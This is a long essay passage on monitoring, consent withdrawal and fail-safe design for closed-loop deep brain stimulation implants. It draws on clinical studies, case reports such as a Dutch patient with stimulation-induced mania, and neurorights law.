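Researchers have tested brain-signal monitoring in people with stimulators, but mainly to track whether treatment is working. Alagapan, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation*, studied ten people with treatment-resistant depression, nine of whom had responded after 24 weeks of stimulation. Six had usable recordings. The team trained a model on five of them to distinguish the first four weeks of treatment, when the patients were still ill, from the last four, when they had recovered. The model's weekly classifications matched the patients' state on a standard depression scale more than 90% of the time.

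The sixth patient, whose data the team had kept out of training, relapsed during the study. The brain score indicated the relapse about five weeks before the depression scale did. The two measures agreed 75% of the time for this patient over the whole period. The five-week lead is the best evidence so far that an implant's recordings could give early warning, but it comes from one relapse that the team analysed afterwards. The team also had to switch stimulation off briefly for each recording, because the pulses interfere with the recording.

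When doctors increased the strength of stimulation, the brain score moved towards "recovered" the following week, while the depression scale showed no consistent change. Alagapan and colleagues take this as a sign that the score responds to treatment. But a controller that optimised the same score might improve it without helping the patient, and a monitor based on that score would still indicate improvement. The monitor therefore needs at least one signal that the controller does not optimise.

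Facial expression could help detect harmful stimulation. The team filmed weekly interviews and trained a model for each patient that could tell illness from recovery by movements of the face, eyes and head. Facial expression and the brain score indicated recovery at similar times. But the stimulation also acts on pathways that control the upper face, so the two signals are not fully independent.

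The closest test of monitoring for harm is *Disruption of neural periodicity predicts clinical response after deep brain stimulation* (Provenza, Reddy and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected more than 48,000 hours of recordings from 12 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Before stimulation began, one brain rhythm rose and fell in a regular daily pattern. The pattern weakened in patients who later improved and persisted in most who did not.

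Two patients became disinhibited in the days after their stimulators were switched on, and their recordings changed at the same time. Clinicians reduced the stimulation at the next visit and the behaviour stopped. The team did not try to build a detector because the episodes were short and it had little reliable information about behaviour. A detector that relied only on the daily pattern could mistake harm for recovery, because the pattern weakened during these episodes as well as during successful treatment.

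Researchers have even less evidence on how to detect mania. The 2026 review *Basal ganglia neurophysiological markers of non-motor symptoms in Parkinson's disease* reports that nobody had yet investigated whether theta activity, a candidate signal, tracks the severity of hypomania. None of the studies above sent a live alarm to a clinician or tested whether monitoring could detect a hijacked device.

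### Clinical review and a common safety record

Clinicians can question the patient, which an implant cannot do, but they see the patient only occasionally. They also have to combine different kinds of evidence, which often conflict. In their October 2026 review, *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Xing, Zhang and Tu conclude that no single test can establish long-term safety. A normal brain scan does not rule out microscopic damage. A change in an electrode's electrical behaviour may come from the tissue, the hardware or the software. A clinical examination finds only problems that have already begun to affect the patient.

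The review mainly covers implants that let paralysed people control computers or robotic limbs, and treats evidence from DBS as only indirectly relevant. It finds that few studies of these implants look for harm systematically. Of 112 studies of interfaces for movement, 17.9% assessed clinical outcomes. The best long-term record of stimulation through electrodes in the cortex covers five people, 27 combined years of implant use and more than 170 million pulses. Researchers recorded 53 occasions when a sensation continued after stimulation stopped. None was painful, and the longest lasted about nine and a half minutes. The researchers supervised these sessions closely and had rules for stopping, so the record is weak evidence about a device that stimulates at home all day.

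Xing and colleagues propose that every centre collect the same minimum set of data:

- the person's health, abilities and medication before surgery, and a tested fallback in case the implant stops working;
- the exact components and software, and where the surgeon placed them;
- time since implantation, hours of use and stimulation delivered, with dates for each software version;
- repeated checks of the person's health, the device and daily functioning, including the burden on caregivers;
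- the course of each adverse event, including how someone detected it, who responded and how quickly;
- the implant's final status, such as removed, left inactive or lost to follow-up.

The dates for each software version would be especially useful for the example device, which receives a new controller every few weeks. Doctors could otherwise blame an episode of mania on the wrong version. The dates could also help a manufacturer find a problem that no individual clinic would see. If 4% of patients became manic under an old controller and 8% under a new one, a manufacturer with 1,000 patients on each would see about 40 cases against 80, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. A psychiatrist with ten patients would expect fewer than one case under either version.

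The proposal combines scheduled checks with reviews triggered by a new symptom or technical change. Staff would repeat an isolated technical measurement under the same conditions, and a clinician would investigate any persistent change. Xing and colleagues stress that nobody has validated this process, and suggest judging it by its false alarms, missed events and delays. Monitoring a depression implant for the threats considered here would require a record of whether each command was authorised, as well as checks of mood and judgement. The dataset has no field for authorisation, and its repeated checks do not explicitly include mood or judgement.

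### When the patient's judgement has changed

Clinicians rely heavily on patients to report how treatment is going, but stimulation can impair the judgement this requires. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson et al., 2024) describes a 73-year-old man with Parkinson's disease and no psychiatric history. About 15 minutes after a change to his stimulation settings, he became agitated and talkative. He could not stop laughing, but he denied feeling euphoric and did not recognise that he was acting impulsively. The clinic reduced the stimulation, but his impulsive behaviour continued after he went home, and he grabbed a waitress in a restaurant. A further adjustment ended the episode.

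His self-reports were sometimes accurate. In an earlier episode, he had told the clinic himself that he felt "hyper". When doctors later reproduced the effect on video, his answers to a standard mood questionnaire changed dramatically, but his rating of his own excitement rose only from 2 or 3 to 5 out of 10. Specific questions may therefore reveal a change that a general one misses. The doctors first suspected stimulation on the right side of the brain, but detailed testing later pointed to the left. They made this mistake even though they knew every setting, so a complete log may not be enough to identify what caused a change.

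Sometimes the patient notices a problem but cannot act on it. Thomson, Segrave and colleagues interviewed six patients and five caregivers for *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2023). One patient, who had no caregiver, described a setting that affected their thinking in a way that would have made it hard to change back without help. That patient had all adjustments made in hospital. An app that shows a warning only to the patient would be a poor safeguard in such a case.

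*Losing Meaning*, a philosophical paper, notes that some DBS patients insist they have not changed when their families say they have, while others believe stimulation has restored their former selves. Relatives can be wrong, since someone who has lived for years with a depressed partner may find ordinary confidence strange.

Studies that compare patients with relatives give a mixed picture:

- Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, followed 40 patients for three months. The 17 relatives who completed a questionnaire reported that patients had become more likely to act without thinking ahead. The patients' own ratings did not change significantly.
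- Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, asked 17 DBS patients and their relatives to look back. Most in both groups thought the patient had become less outgoing and more anxious or emotionally unstable. They disagreed about agreeableness: eight patients thought theirs had increased, while several relatives saw a decrease.
- Mellace, Mameli and colleagues (2025), in *Triple perspective*, found that patients, caregivers and neurologists largely agreed six months after surgery. On a scale of 0 to 10, they rated psychological improvement at 6.4, 6.1 and 5.9 on average.
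- Mosley, Breakspear and colleagues (2018), in *Caregiver burden and caregiver appraisal of psychiatric symptoms*, studied 64 patients and their caregivers and found that stimulation did not alter how caregivers judged the patients' psychiatric symptoms.

The evidence that patients overlook changes is weaker than it first appears. Pham and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared the two sets of ratings directly, and their study had no comparison group of patients without stimulators. It can be misleading to infer that two groups differ because a change is statistically significant in only one of them. In *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation* (Levy, Zurawel and colleagues, 2023), clinicians and caregivers rated the speech of 48 patients as significantly less intelligible after surgery. The change in the patients' own ratings just missed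 significance, even though they reported a larger average decline than the clinicians did.

The reassuring results have limits too. Mellace and colleagues' scale ran from no improvement to major improvement, so nobody could use it to record that a patient had got worse. Their patients had also passed careful screening and had no serious cognitive problems. Average ratings months after surgery show that most patients' reports are reliable in ordinary treatment, but not how reliable the same people's reports would be during a manic episode, when reliability matters most for a threat model.

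Relatives can only report changes they know to look for. An Australian study summarised in *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* found that patients and caregivers seemed to have limited awareness of the risk of personality change. For the example device, the psychiatrist could ask the patient before surgery to choose a contact, and then ask that person about observable things such as hours of sleep, spending and arguments. A relative could be the person misusing the device, so the patient should be able to choose someone outside the household.

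### Telling one's own actions from the system's

Experiments suggest that patients cannot reliably detect harmful stimulation by noticing actions that do not feel like their own, because this feeling can be absent when stimulation caused the action and present when it did not. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* describes Nancy Smith, a paralysed woman whose implant let her play an on-screen piano by imagining that she was playing it. The system detected her intention hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to play, and the piano seemed to her to play itself even though she had chosen the tune.

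The opposite error also occurs. *Mine Works Better* reviews experiments with brain-controlled devices in which participants given false feedback felt in control of actions they were not controlling. According to *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, stimulating areas involved in planning movement can create an urge to move, or a movement that patients regard as their own. Stimulating the primary motor area, which sends commands to the muscles, can instead produce movements that feel imposed from outside.

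People's sense of having caused an action seems to depend partly on whether the result matches what they expected. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* describes experiments in which a paralysed man used an implant to move his hand and rated how responsible he felt for the movement. His ratings varied with signals in his motor cortex that reflected whether the sensory feedback matched what he expected.

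When stimulation affects mood, the person has no such mismatch to notice. Someone who books an expensive holiday while elated has reasons for doing so and carries out every step. If a doctor asks whether the decision was theirs, they can honestly say yes, even if the stimulation made the cost seem unimportant. The man with Parkinson's disease came closer to noticing a conflict, because he felt that he both wanted and did not want to act as he did.

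### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the event it looks for is rare. Suppose 10,000 people have the example device and a monitor checks each of them every hour. It catches 99% of real events and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks. If only one device has a real event in a year, the monitor raises about 87,600 false alarms in that year. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the actual rates for a brain implant.

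Each device produces about 8.8 false alarms a year (8,760 hours × 0.001). All 10,000 devices produce 87,600 false alarms a year and an average of 0.99 real ones, so only about one alarm in 88,000 is real. A clinic with 200 patients would receive roughly five alarms a day and would probably never see a real one, so its staff would soon have good reason to ignore them.

A manufacturer could require confirmation before alerting anyone. The table shows how much this helps, under three different assumptions.

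| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms a year, all devices | Chance of catching the real event | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive check | 87,600 | 99% | 1 in 88,000 |
| Two positive checks in a row, with independent errors | 88 | 98% | 1 in 90 |
| Two positive checks in a row, where half of all false positives repeat an hour later | 43,800 | 98% | 1 in 45,000 |
| One positive check, confirmed by a separate signal that is wrong 1% of the time and catches 90% of real events | 876 | 89% | 1 in 980 |

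Repeating the check works very well if the errors are independent, but they usually are not. Poor sleep, a missed dose of medication or a loose connection can disturb a signal for hours, so the second check tends to repeat the first one's mistake. Provenza and colleagues had a similar problem because they recorded every ten minutes and successive recordings resembled each other. One of their simpler models gave the expected result in all five brain hemispheres of patients who improved, but in only two of the five after they corrected for this resemblance.

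A separate signal can help even if it is less accurate than the first. In the table, the second signal has ten times the false alarm rate of the brain monitor, but adding it removes 99% of false alarms. However, the system then misses 11% of real events instead of 1%. The benefit also depends on the two signals' errors being independent. A patient's mood rating is a poor second signal for a depression score, because the same stimulation can distort both. A relative's account or a sleep record from a separate wearable device would be better.

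Another option is to monitor people most closely when harm is most likely. Coutinho and colleagues put the rate of stimulation-induced elevated mood at about 4 to 15% of patients after DBS at a common Parkinson's target. Suppose 4% of people with the example device become manic in the two weeks after it is first switched on. With the same hourly monitor, 10,000 people would generate about 3,360 false alarms and 396 real ones in those two weeks. About one alarm in ten would be real, because mania is far more common in this period. A clinic could reasonably follow up every alarm.

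The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what happens after an alarm. False alarms can be more frequent if they lead to a request for a phone call than if they automatically change treatment.

### The privacy cost of monitoring

A monitor that can detect mania or despair must collect information about a person's state of mind. *Low-frequency activity in the subthalamic nucleus informs about the acute neuropsychiatric state*, a 2026 study of 14 people with Parkinson's disease, found that recordings from their implants were related to their mental state at the time and to how it changed after medication. These implants were stimulators for a movement disorder, so an implant can reveal something about mood even if its makers didn't design it to.

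The law may not protect the most sensitive information. Scientific American reports that Chile and four US states have passed laws protecting direct recordings of nerve activity. The ethicists Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany fear that these laws do not cover what companies infer, such as a person's mental health, by combining these recordings with other data. The example device's daily depression score may reveal more than the recording it is computed from.

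Stored recordings can also become more revealing over time. Bagley and colleagues cite a study that identified more than fifty kinds of mental process from brain scans other researchers had archived for unrelated purposes. They advise companies to base how long they keep data on what future software may be able to extract from it.

At 8.8 false alarms per patient a year, a clinic would have a reason to inspect each patient's brain recordings about every six weeks, almost always needlessly. Reducing false alarms would therefore protect privacy as well as save staff time. The implant could also analyse signals inside the body and send out only an alarm. This would expose less data, but it would leave an investigator with little to examine if someone later suspected tampering.

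The checks differ in how much they reveal about the patient. Signed command records and measurements of delivered current show the treatment but not, by themselves, how the patient feels. They are also the best of the five sources for detecting an intruder, so there is a strong case for running them all the time. Mood monitoring and reports from relatives reveal much more, but they are also the most likely to find a misaligned objective. A reasonable compromise for the example device would be to use these two intensively for a few weeks after surgery and after each major change to the controller, and then only as far as the patient agrees. Patients who choose less monitoring would accept a greater risk that a slow change goes unnoticed.

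## Withdrawing consent

If monitoring shows that stimulation is changing a patient for the worse, the decision whether to stop it normally belongs, in medicine, to the patient. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, hold that a doctor may treat only with the informed consent of a patient who has decision-making capacity, meaning the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a choice about treatment. The doctor must follow such a patient's wish even when it goes against medical advice, both for the first operation and for problems during treatment.

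A closed-loop implant complicates withdrawing consent because the treatment keeps changing after the patient has agreed to it and may change what the patient wants.

### What consent covers

Patients who consent to constant DBS agree to a strength that a clinician sets, while those who consent to a closed-loop device agree to a rule for choosing strengths and do not approve each choice. A clinician can explain a threshold rule and its limits in a few minutes. A frozen model is harder to explain, but its makers can describe how they tested it. A patient whose controller keeps learning agrees to a process that will produce rules nobody has seen yet. The example device could receive a dozen or more new controllers in its first year.

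The patient could more usefully consent to the limits on stimulation, the goal of the retraining and the data it uses than to every new version of the controller, since hardly anyone could judge a long list of numbers. The company could release new versions within those terms but would have to ask again before changing the terms. If it began retraining the controller to increase app use, it would be acting without consent, even if every pulse stayed within the limits.

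A patient may also want to withdraw only partly, for example by keeping the treatment but refusing to let the company store brain recordings. The example device should therefore let a patient stop five processes separately. The table shows who can usually stop each one in today's devices. The entries below the first row are inferred from how current systems work, and products differ, so an analyst should check the entries against the actual device.

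| Process | What else stops with it | Who can stop it today |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | The treatment itself | Often the patient, if the patient programmer has an off switch; otherwise a clinician |
| Sensing | Automatic adjustment, because the controller has no signal to follow | Usually a clinician, who can change the device to constant stimulation |
| Data sharing | Retraining on this patient's data, and review from a distance | The patient can stop new uploads by disconnecting the phone or home monitor; only the company can delete what it already holds |
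| Model updates | Improvements to the controller, and security fixes if both come in one package | No approved adaptive DBS system has a controller that keeps learning; a patient can decline an ordinary update that requires a clinic visit, but cannot reverse one alone |
| Remote access | Adjustments from a distance | The patient can switch off a phone that relays commands; disabling the implant's own radio takes a clinician |

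None of the five requires surgery, but removing the hardware does. *Mind the gap*, a 2025 article on research implants, notes that people can keep a deactivated implant, although it may shift in the body or make an MRI scan unsafe. Removal carries risks similar to those of the original surgery.

DBS patients have less control over their treatment than people who take tablets. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert point out that a patient can stop a drug immediately, and can break off magnetic stimulation through the scalp at any moment, but depends largely on the doctor for an implant's settings. An off switch does not fully solve this, because stopping some kinds of stimulation abruptly is dangerous.

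### Whether hijacking always reduces autonomy

Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) argue in *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* that hijacking, which is stimulation without consent, does not necessarily reduce a person's autonomy. They accept that it can do serious damage, but say it can also strengthen some parts of that autonomy while weakening others.

The argument separates decisional autonomy, the ability to make decisions based on one's own desires and plans, from practical autonomy, the ability to carry those plans out. It also draws on a disagreement about what makes a desire someone's own. On internalist accounts, a desire is a person's own if they endorse it on reflection. An addict's desire for a drug fails this test if the addict wishes not to have it. Externalist accounts also require the desire to have arisen in an acceptable way, so a desire that a stranger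 produced may not count even if the person is content with it.

Pugh and colleagues apply these ideas to three invented patients:

- Alex has DBS for Parkinson's disease, and a malicious stranger gains the power to switch it off. If the stranger does so, Alex can still make his own decisions but can no longer act on many of them. Someone who hacked a pacemaker could do much the same, so this threat is not peculiar to brain implants.
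- Betty agreed to DBS for severe anorexia and began to eat better. She then became reluctant to continue, because she regards anorexia as part of who she is. Her worried parents consider taking control of her device.
- Carl's stimulation relieves his tremor but makes him hypersexual, so he uses it only at home. A stranger switches it on while he is in town, and he sexually harasses someone. Afterwards he feels no different, and begins to doubt whether any of his actions are his own.

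Betty's case is the strongest support for the paper's conclusion. Suppose her parents restarted the stimulation, and Betty then wanted to eat and endorsed that desire on reflection. An internalist would call her eating autonomous. An externalist could reply that Betty would object to how she acquired the desire. The stimulation might also make her better at weighing decisions in general while violating the one decision she had made about stimulation.

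The conclusion is sound, but it does not give Betty's parents the authority to act. Pugh and colleagues compare stimulation with pain relief. A patient may prefer being lucid and in pain to being comfortable and confused. A doctor who gives the drug anyway fails to respect the patient's autonomy, even if the drug enables the patient to do much more.

Carl's case concerns freedom from domination, which a person lacks whenever someone else could interfere with them at will. An enslaved person whose owner never gives an order is still not free in this sense. Likewise, an insecure implant makes its user less free even before anyone attacks it. A threat model should therefore count all unauthorised control as a failure, even by people who mean well, especially as an implant cannot check an intruder's motives.

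### What earlier consent can authorise

If a patient has agreed to let someone else control the device, that control is not hijacking. Pugh and colleagues imagine a convicted sex offender whose implant reduces his urges. Most of the worry about autonomy disappears if he has authorised the criminal justice authorities to activate it. The worry is much greater if they activate it when he accepted the implant on the understanding that he alone would control it, even if the stimulation helps him resist an urge.

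A closed-loop controller resembles the authorities in this example because it also determines when to stimulate without asking the patient. The patient's earlier consent can cover those decisions and affect who is responsible for what follows. On one account the paper discusses, a drunk driver is responsible for driving because he chose to drink. Similarly, a patient who freely chose the treatment and foresaw its likely effects may be responsible for impulsive acts under stimulation.

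Consent requires foresight, which limits what consent to a learning controller can justify. A patient accepts a definite risk when told that about 4% of people on a tested device become manic, but foresees very little when agreeing to whatever the controller might learn. That earlier agreement is therefore weak support for a later version that behaves differently.

The paper ends with the open question of whether replacing a patient's judgement with a closed-loop device's algorithm, with consent, is always more respectful than replacing it with a kind person's judgement, without consent. Consent should usually make the algorithm more respectful, because the patient chose it and can dismiss it. But if the patient cannot stop the device, their past consent no longer gives them any control. A working means of withdrawal therefore matters more for a closed-loop device than for a course of tablets.

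### The Dutch patient

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man, treated in the Netherlands, whose capacity to decide depended on the setting of his stimulator. He was three years into DBS for advanced Parkinson's disease, and stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to make decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help.

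When the doctors changed the settings, the patient's mood returned to normal and he regained his insight and judgement. But he then moved so poorly that he could not leave his bed, and no setting in between controlled both the mania and the movement problems. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well.

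The doctors asked the patient to choose while the stimulation was off, when they judged him competent. He chose to be stimulated and stay on the ward, and they had him legally committed, as he wished.

Pugh and colleagues compare this with a Ulysses contract, in which people bind their future selves, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. The man gave up his future ability to make competent decisions for the sake of what mattered most to him over the rest of his life.

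Asking him with the stimulation off was reasonable, because only then did he have capacity. But he was bedridden when he chose, and may have been willing to accept almost anything to be able to move. His choice also would not have settled every later dispute. If he had asked to stop after a year on the ward, while manic, his doctors would have had to hold him to the earlier decision, accept a refusal from someone without capacity, or turn the stimulation down and ask again. Asking again would let him reconsider with capacity, but would leave him bedridden for a while each time.

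Aggression raises the same problem as mania. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who attacked medical staff and his family two days after surgery, and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression varied with the strength of stimulation. If such a patient shouted that he wanted the device off, the demand might be a symptom or a reasonable response to something he could feel going wrong.

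### Four rules for a disputed refusal

The simplest rule is to follow what the patient wants now. Nobody has to judge which version of the patient is the real one, and nobody else gets a veto. But the stimulation may have produced the wish. Some patients have asked for more stimulation than was good for them. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman who wanted to continue stimulation that had made her noticeably happier but had not helped her obsessive-compulsive disorder. This problem is more serious for requests to continue than for requests to stop, because stimulation that harms people by making them feel wonderful will rarely make them want less of it.

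Doctors can instead reduce the stimulation and ask again, as the Dutch team did, but the illness may then affect the answer. A person whose severe depression has returned may refuse a treatment that was helping, or agree to anything that promises relief. For the example device, doctors would have to choose between an answer given under stimulation and one given under depression. Reducing stimulation in someone who objects also overrides their wish before anyone has established that the wish is invalid.

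An advance directive, a statement written before it is needed, lets patients decide which of their later wishes should count. But they write it before they know what living with the device is like. A directive written before surgery may also refer to a controller that the company has since replaced many times. If a patient still has capacity, enforcing the directive means overriding a valid refusal.

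The last rule lets someone the patient has chosen decide. A person who knows the patient well may notice a change that the patient and the clinic have missed, but could also override a valid refusal. Betty's parents could sincerely attribute her refusal to her illness. Any refusal could be explained this way, which would make disagreeing with the treatment proof of incapacity. Some decision-makers will also have their own reasons to want the patient to stay on stimulation, and a few will be abusive. Replacing the person with software would not remove the danger. If the "guardian" model that Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose could block a refusal as well as a pulse, part of the product would decide whether the patient may stop treatment.

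The table applies the four rules to three cases. The third is the woman from the 1986 report who compulsively used the stimulator she had received for pain. None of the three patients is known to have written a formal directive, so the directive column shows what an earlier statement would imply if it counted as a directive.

| Case | Current wish | Stimulation reduced | Advance directive | Chosen third party |
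|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Dutch patient | No valid answer while manic | Continue | Continue | Unknown |
| Betty | Stop | Probably stop | Continue, going by her original consent | Continue, if her parents decide |
| The woman with the pain implant | Varies: sometimes limits, sometimes more | Give the device back, as she demanded after a short break | Limit access, if she wrote it when she begged for limits | Probably limit access |

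No rule gives a good answer in every case, so the order in which a clinic uses them matters. It makes sense to start with the patient's current wish and presume that the patient has capacity. The other rules should apply only if there is specific evidence that the patient lacks the capacity to make the decision in question. For example, someone too elated to judge a business deal may still understand what it means to stop sending brain recordings to a company.

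Clinics should also accept a refusal more readily than a request for more stimulation. If a clinic wrongly pauses stimulation, it can usually start again, although a relapse in the meantime can be serious. If it wrongly continues, it is altering the brain of someone who has validly refused.

### Removal against the user's wish

Consent can fail in the opposite direction, when a patient loses a device she wants to keep. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, received an experimental implant from the US company NeuroVista in 2010. The implant recorded her brain activity through electrodes but did not stimulate her brain, and a handheld unit warned her when a seizure was likely, in time to take medication. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*, she had no seizures during the two-year trial.

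NeuroVista then ran out of money. Leggett tried to buy the implant, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage. She was the last participant to have hers removed, and her seizures came back. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews over six years with a participant whom the newspaper identifies as Leggett. It reports that she gained new abilities to act through the device and suffered lasting trauma after losing it. It describes her case as the first reported of its kind and as possible evidence that the removal infringed her rights. Ienca has compared the removal to taking out someone's organ without consent.

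*Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a magazine article based partly on interviews with Leggett, makes the case less clear-cut. She was grateful to the people involved, who let her keep the implant for as long as they could. Once the company was gone, she would have had no support if the battery ran out, a lead broke or the site became infected. She had to choose between surgery and a device that would soon stop working. The case report also cites the right to physical and mental integrity in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but the Charter would not have governed a US company's trial in Australia. The moral argument is stronger than the legal one, and it implies that a company should set aside money for continued support before the first operation.

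Another participant in the same trial, Hannah Galvin, wanted her device removed. Its warning light flashed almost constantly because she was having more than 100 seizures a day without knowing it. *From 'magical' to 'rip it out'* (Lawler, 2023) reports that she felt as if somebody else were in her head, and that removal was a great relief. She had complained, but felt that nobody at NeuroVista took her seriously. Yet when a journalist asked about the trial at the time, she said her life was fine. A clinic therefore cannot assume that patients are content because they have not asked to withdraw.

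The medical literature rarely discusses what patients want in these situations. Vooijs and colleagues reviewed 100 publications on removing neural devices, of which 83% mentioned medical complications and 12% mentioned autonomy. Some use the term "forced explantation", because patients may feel unable to influence a removal that doctors present as medically necessary. One participant in a trial of DBS for depression described removal as losing the treatment that was keeping her alive. A user of the example device could face the same loss.

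### What the law provides

Chile has gone further than most countries in protecting brain data. According to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, a 2021 constitutional amendment requires science and technology to respect physical and mental integrity. It also requires the law to specially protect brain activity and information derived from it.

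In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the US company Emotiv to delete the brain data its consumer headset had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped initiate the amendment. Some commentators think ordinary privacy law could have produced much the same result.

The ruling helps someone who wants a company to erase stored recordings. It did not concern stimulation or settle how the law should treat information inferred from recordings. As of April 2026, a bill to turn the amendment into detailed rules had passed the Senate and was before the Chamber of Deputies.

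UNESCO adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology on 12 November 2025. Global Issues' *Mind over machine* (2025) reports that it promotes freedom of thought, meaning that people keep control over their own minds and bodies, and quotes a UNESCO official calling for redress and compensation. But Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes that the Recommendation is not legally binding. It gives patients no right to withdraw consent that is enforceable against a clinic or company unless their country makes it law.

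Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It covers a system's effect as well as its purpose, so a company might breach it without meaning to manipulate anyone.

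Recital 29, which explains the ban, says that brain-machine interfaces could make such manipulation easier. It also says that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment carried out to medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent. A controller that treats depression with the patient's consent would therefore normally fall outside the ban. If a company secretly retrained the controller to increase app use, it would be harder to defend as treatment, though a regulator would still have to show significant harm. The ban includes no procedure for withdrawing consent to stimulation.

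Where a company relies on consent to process personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people withdraw that consent at any time and requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting. For the stimulation itself, patients still depend mainly on the medical principle that a doctor needs their consent to treat them.

### A revocation procedure for the example device

The following procedure gives priority to a refusal by a patient with capacity, even though this means some patients will stop a treatment that was helping them. The time limits are illustrative and untested.

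1. Before surgery, the psychiatrist records the patient's consent to stimulation, sensing, data sharing, model updates and remote access as five separate decisions. The patient writes down how to handle a disputed refusal and names a contact, who can be someone from outside the household.
2. Also before surgery, the company sets aside money for support, new batteries and removal, in case it closes or abandons the product.
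3. The patient can withdraw any of the five consents through the app, by telephone or by telling any member of the clinic's staff, without giving a reason. An app alone would fail a patient whose partner controls the phone.
4. The company and clinic immediately stop whichever of data sharing, model updates and remote access the patient has refused. The company offers security fixes separately, so that refusing a new controller does not leave the implant exposed.
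5. If the patient refuses sensing, the device changes to a constant setting that the psychiatrist and patient have already tried. If the patient refuses stimulation, a clinician contacts them the same day, in private, to confirm that the request is theirs and explain the risks of stopping suddenly. Until this is settled, nobody may increase the stimulation.
6. The psychiatrist presumes that the patient has capacity. Unless there is specific evidence against this, such as several nights with almost no sleep, the clinic ends the stimulation at a medically safe pace. Disagreeing with the psychiatrist does not count as evidence.
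7. If there is such evidence, a doctor with no ties to the company or the treating team assesses the patient within two days. The doctor does so at the current setting and, if it is safe and still necessary, at a lower one.
8. The clinic follows the answer the patient gives with capacity. If the patient has capacity at both settings but gives different answers, the refusal prevails, because continuing requires consent. If the patient has capacity at neither, the doctor turns to the written statement and then to the contact's account of what the patient values. The contact cannot overrule a patient who has capacity.
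9. If nobody has established a lack of capacity within a week, the refusal takes effect.
10. When the patient withdraws consent to data sharing, the company deletes the stored recordings, mood ratings and depression scores, and lists anything the law obliges it to keep. It also tells the patient whether a controller used by other people has already learned from the data, since deleting the recordings will not undo that.
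11. The patient decides separately whether to have the hardware removed. Except in a medical emergency, surgeons leave it in place until the patient agrees to an operation.
12. A patient who wants to start again gives fresh consent, after hearing what has changed in the controller since they stopped.

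## Designing a device to fail safely

Unlike many machines, a brain stimulator may not be safest when it is off, because some patients become dangerously ill if stimulation stops suddenly. Designers therefore have to plan a fallback mode, the validated state a device enters when it detects a fault or a suspected attack. The right fallback mode depends on the patient's illness and on what has gone wrong.

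### What happens when stimulation stops

In Parkinson's disease, suddenly stopping stimulation brings back stiffness and slowness and, in some patients, triggers a life-threatening withdrawal syndrome. *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes* (Pötter-Nerger, Löhle and Höglinger, 2024) presents the German guideline on this syndrome. Over hours to days, the patient becomes almost unable to move, develops a fever and may lose control of automatic functions such as blood pressure. Extra medication alone does not work, so the main treatment is to restart stimulation as soon as possible.

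The guideline describes a hospital where 15 of 434 DBS patients went two to three months without stimulation because their hardware was infected. Twelve managed at home, although their movement became much worse. The other three needed intensive care, and two of them died.

Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson’s Disease Patients*, found a lower risk. Among 210 patients, 28 had a battery run out, and three of those needed intensive care. The reported rate of 1.4% includes the 182 patients whose batteries never failed. Among those who lost stimulation, the rate was about 11%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 2% to 28%.

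Pötter-Nerger and colleagues list the patients who seem most at risk, including those who have had stimulation for more than five years and those who respond so well that they need little medication. Switching off a device may therefore be more dangerous the longer it has been in use and the better it works.

Switching off a working stimulator can cause the same emergency as a broken device or a dead battery. *Parkinsonism-Hyperpyrexia Syndrome*, a review of published cases, includes two patients whose stimulators had been switched off. Both recovered after doctors switched the stimulators back on, and one also received a new generator. An intruder who could only send an "off" command could still endanger a patient's life.

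When deep brain stimulation (DBS) stops, tremor can surge and then settle. In *Unravelling delayed therapy escape after thalamic deep brain stimulation for essential tremor*, Sajonz, Frommer and colleagues (2022) tested 12 people with essential tremor, a disorder that makes the hands shake. Their tremor worsened as soon as stimulation stopped. After 72 hours the surge had passed, but the tremor was still worse than with stimulation on. DBS was already losing its effect in all 12, so other patients may react differently. In *Tolerance and tremor rebound following long-term chronic thalamic stimulation* (1999), the evidence for a rebound in 22 people with Parkinson's disease fell just short of statistical significance, but some of them needed stimulation day and night.

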